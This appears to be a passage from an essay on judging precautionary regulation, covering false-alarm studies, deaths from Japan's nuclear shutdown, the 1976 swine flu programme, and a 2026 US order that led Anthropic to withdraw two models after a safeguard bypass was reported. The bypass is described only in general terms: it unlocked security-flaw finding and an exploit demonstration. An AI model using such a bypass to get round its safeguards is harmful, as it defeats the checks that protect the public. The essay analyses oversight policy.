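| No government had acted | 11 |
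| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

These figures don't show how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of regulations. Most came from a few works that complain about needless alarms. The study is better evidence of how reliable such critics' lists are. Critics probably choose their strongest examples, so if nearly a third of those were real risks, readers should be wary of the lists. But the lists may also omit needless restrictions on obscure products, and they can't include products that nobody developed for fear of a ban.

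The count also depends on how one treats the undecided cases. If governments had restricted all 32 of these products and activities and all proved harmless, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to check precaution against history but thinks the criteria can make an unknown risk look real. He objects, for instance, that Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. If he is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the undecided cases.

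Even when the risk is real, a restriction can be a mistake if it does more harm than it prevents. Hansen and Tickner class "DDT and malaria" as a real risk, but this doesn't refute the critics' claim that the loss of the pesticide caused a resurgence of malaria.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. That goes further than their evidence, because they compare their four cases with a volume of case studies that were all missed dangers. However, the volume's editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, yet they report that the US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the early 1980s.

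### Deaths from a precaution

Researchers can sometimes measure the harm a precaution causes. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan stopped producing nuclear power and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied the effect on mortality in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. When electricity is expensive, people may heat their homes too little in cold weather, which can kill them. Death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause, so these deaths show up only in statistics.

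A research brief from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, discusses an earlier version of the study and compares the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the accident. It cites an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 in total. If the study's estimates hold for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people than that within four years.

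This is good evidence that the shutdown did serious harm, but it doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. That depends on the accidents it might have prevented, since closing other reactors could not save anyone from the one that had already happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown caused 1,400 deaths and that another accident would have killed 14,000 people. The shutdown would have saved lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. The evacuation was a precaution too, so too much caution may also have caused some of its 1,232 deaths.

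The Japanese shutdown would probably not be a false alarm under Hansen and colleagues' definition, because Fukushima had shown that the danger was real, but the shutdown could still have been a wrongful intervention.

An AI regulator could collect similar evidence if it restricted a model for long enough. For example, if a vetted-access programme had room for only half of the qualified hospitals, the regulator could choose them by lottery, and researchers could compare how quickly the two groups repaired their software. Without a lottery, the hospitals with access might be the ones with better security staff.

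### Good decisions that turn out badly

A decision to intervene may have been reasonable even if the threat proves to be a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December because of a possible link between the vaccine and a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

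Hansen and Tickner include this among their four false alarms but doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. A rough calculation supports them. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that financial loss in a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7 percent. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects and the value of the lives saved.

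The process was worse than the decision. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this. Its leading official and a few members rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. They had a point, since doctors had given no more than about a quarter of the doses by the time the flu had spread widely in 1957. But an open discussion would have tested that reason and left a record of it.

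Saccharin is a clearer case of bad luck. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the US government required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have the same effect in humans, which nobody could have known at the time. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. A regulator that approves a model for release without looking at an alarming test result has decided badly even if the model never hurts anyone.

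### The order of 12 June 2026

The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is harder to judge because the government has disclosed little of its evidence. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 is its filtered public version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
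| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign nationals to use either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

#### What each side said

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the warning reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary.

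The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026).

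Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter to Anthropic. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The officials' public comments were mostly about the bypass and Anthropic's response to it. Officials also disagreed about the company. A senior official blamed its "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), but five days later President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*).

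Anthropic argued that the bypass had allowed only routine security work. It later reported that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same software flaws. It said every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained.

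#### Why the controls ended

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic made three promises. According to Sobhan, the company promised to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic says its stricter filter also blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But none of the three promises is a test result that could show whether the original alarm was justified. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when the department partly lifted the controls on 26 June, it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

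#### What independent lawyers thought

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The letter raised more doubts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries to restrict foreign nationals from every country. It also doubts that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives its weights or code.

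The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had consistently treated remote access to software as outside export controls. But it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. The department has used private letters like this one fairly regularly for semiconductor exports, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

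Whether the order was lawful does not settle whether it was a mistake, since a lawful order may stop something harmless and an unlawful one may prevent a disaster.

#### Judging the order on what officials knew

Officials had good reason to investigate urgently because a credible source had warned them about a model whose developer had called its underlying abilities too dangerous for general release. But many security experts think that every current model has some bypass, so finding one in Fable 5 was almost as likely if its safeguards were strong as if they were weak. The discovery was therefore little evidence of weak safeguards, and officials needed to know how much the bypass unlocked.

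Before the order took effect, Anthropic told them that other models could do the same work, a claim they could have checked within hours by giving the task to another public model. That check would have been incomplete, because the same technique might also have unlocked more dangerous work. Anthropic says it did not, and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic is the only source for both claims.

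The order was broad, covering every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein notes that a control on staff access could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The bypass makes it especially hard to explain why the order included Mythos 5, since that model's vetted users already had fewer safeguards to get around. Officials may have had another reason. Herrera and Nolan relay a report that the government suspected that one foreign company with access had ties to China. But a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request several weeks earlier, so removing individual users was possible.

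The government could have restricted only Fable 5, or asked Anthropic to send all security questions to a weaker model while testers studied the bypass. Because these options existed, a full withdrawal needed a stronger justification. Suppose a week's withdrawal costs $500 million and prevents $20 billion of damage if the bypass is serious. Withdrawal is then better than doing nothing if the probability of a serious bypass is above 2.5 percent. If a temporary filter would cost $50 million and prevent 80 percent of the damage, withdrawal is better than the filter only if that probability is above about 11 percent.

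If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had rejected the simplest alternative, a short voluntary pause. That would make the government's decision to compel a pause more reasonable, but it wouldn't justify the order's breadth.

The strongest point in the order's favour is that it could be reversed. Anthropic hosted both models and could switch them back on, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid might have done lasting damage. But the restriction had no announced end date, and some of its effects outlasted it, such as the extra false alarms from the stricter filter. Some European lawmakers also took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

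Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". A government facing an imminent attack may have to skip a review, but the US government could still have given Anthropic its evidence in writing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence.

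On the public evidence, holding Fable 5 back for a few days was defensible. Officials had an alarming report, could not be sure how much the bypass unlocked, and could easily reverse the hold. Including Mythos 5, covering every foreign national and leaving the end date open are much harder to justify. A secret assessment could change this judgement, but Kessler's reported testimony gave none of its findings.

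#### What remains undisclosed

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June for most of the missing information. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the government had tested those models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the restriction.

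The public accounts still don't explain what the government's own testers had found by 12 June or how foreign intelligence services were likely to get the models. Outsiders can therefore judge the order's design much better than they can judge whether the danger was real.

### A record made at the time

Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if officials had written down their reasoning on 12 June and released it later. People who know how a decision turned out tend to misremember how likely that outcome seemed beforehand. A short record that they cannot edit afterwards prevents this. The example uses the illustrative figures above.

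| Entry | Example for a one-week withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 20 percent chance that the bypass gives dangerous help that weaker models cannot give |
| Reason | A report from a credible tester; no independent test yet |
| Expected cost of wrongful intervention | 80% × $500 million = $400 million |
| Expected cost of wrongful inaction | 20% × $20 billion = $4 billion |
| Best alternative, and why officials rejected it | A temporary filter, which would leave $800 million of expected harm |
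| Result that would show a mistake | Independent testers try the bypass on harder tasks and get nothing beyond what weaker models provide |
| Date of review | Seven days later, when the withdrawal ends unless officials renew it |

The entry stating which result would show a mistake needs the most care. "No attack occurred" is a poor choice, because it would also be true if the withdrawal had prevented an attack. Retesting the withdrawn model can help show whether the withdrawal was necessary. Developers should therefore keep secure copies of the models that regulators restrict, so that testers can retest them when methods improve.

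If the test in the example finds nothing, the withdrawal was a wrongful intervention, but not necessarily a bad decision. Officials had given this result an 80 percent chance and still expected the withdrawal to be worthwhile. They should worry about their judgement if such results are much more common than they forecast. Of ten dangers they rate at 20 percent each, about two should turn out to be real.

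Forecasts of catastrophe are almost impossible to check in this way. If each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 20 releases without one would be 82 percent. If the risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 98 percent. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are therefore little evidence of which figure is right. Forecasts of test results, bypasses and smaller incidents are more useful because they can be checked sooner and more often.

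Developers should keep the same kind of record when they release a model. Anthropic had warned at Fable 5's launch that people would probably find some bypasses, so finding one did not contradict its forecast. Anthropic would have left a better record if it had also stated how serious a bypass would have to be for it to withdraw the model. The government could have objected to that standard before the launch, and both sides could have applied it on 12 June.

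Some records will contain secrets, such as the details of a bypass that still works. An agency can give a sealed copy to a court or a legislative committee on the day of the decision and publish a redacted version once the developer has fixed the problem. Courts may ask for such documents anyway. In Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record that officials submitted to justify their actions "slim".

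Regulators also need to keep a record when they leave a model alone, because otherwise their files will contain only the warnings they acted on. When a model narrowly avoids restriction, the regulator might record a 5 percent chance that testers will find a serious bypass within three months, and name the team that will look for one. If the team finds one, the regulator can restrict the model before anyone is hurt and check whether it had good reason to think the risk was so low.
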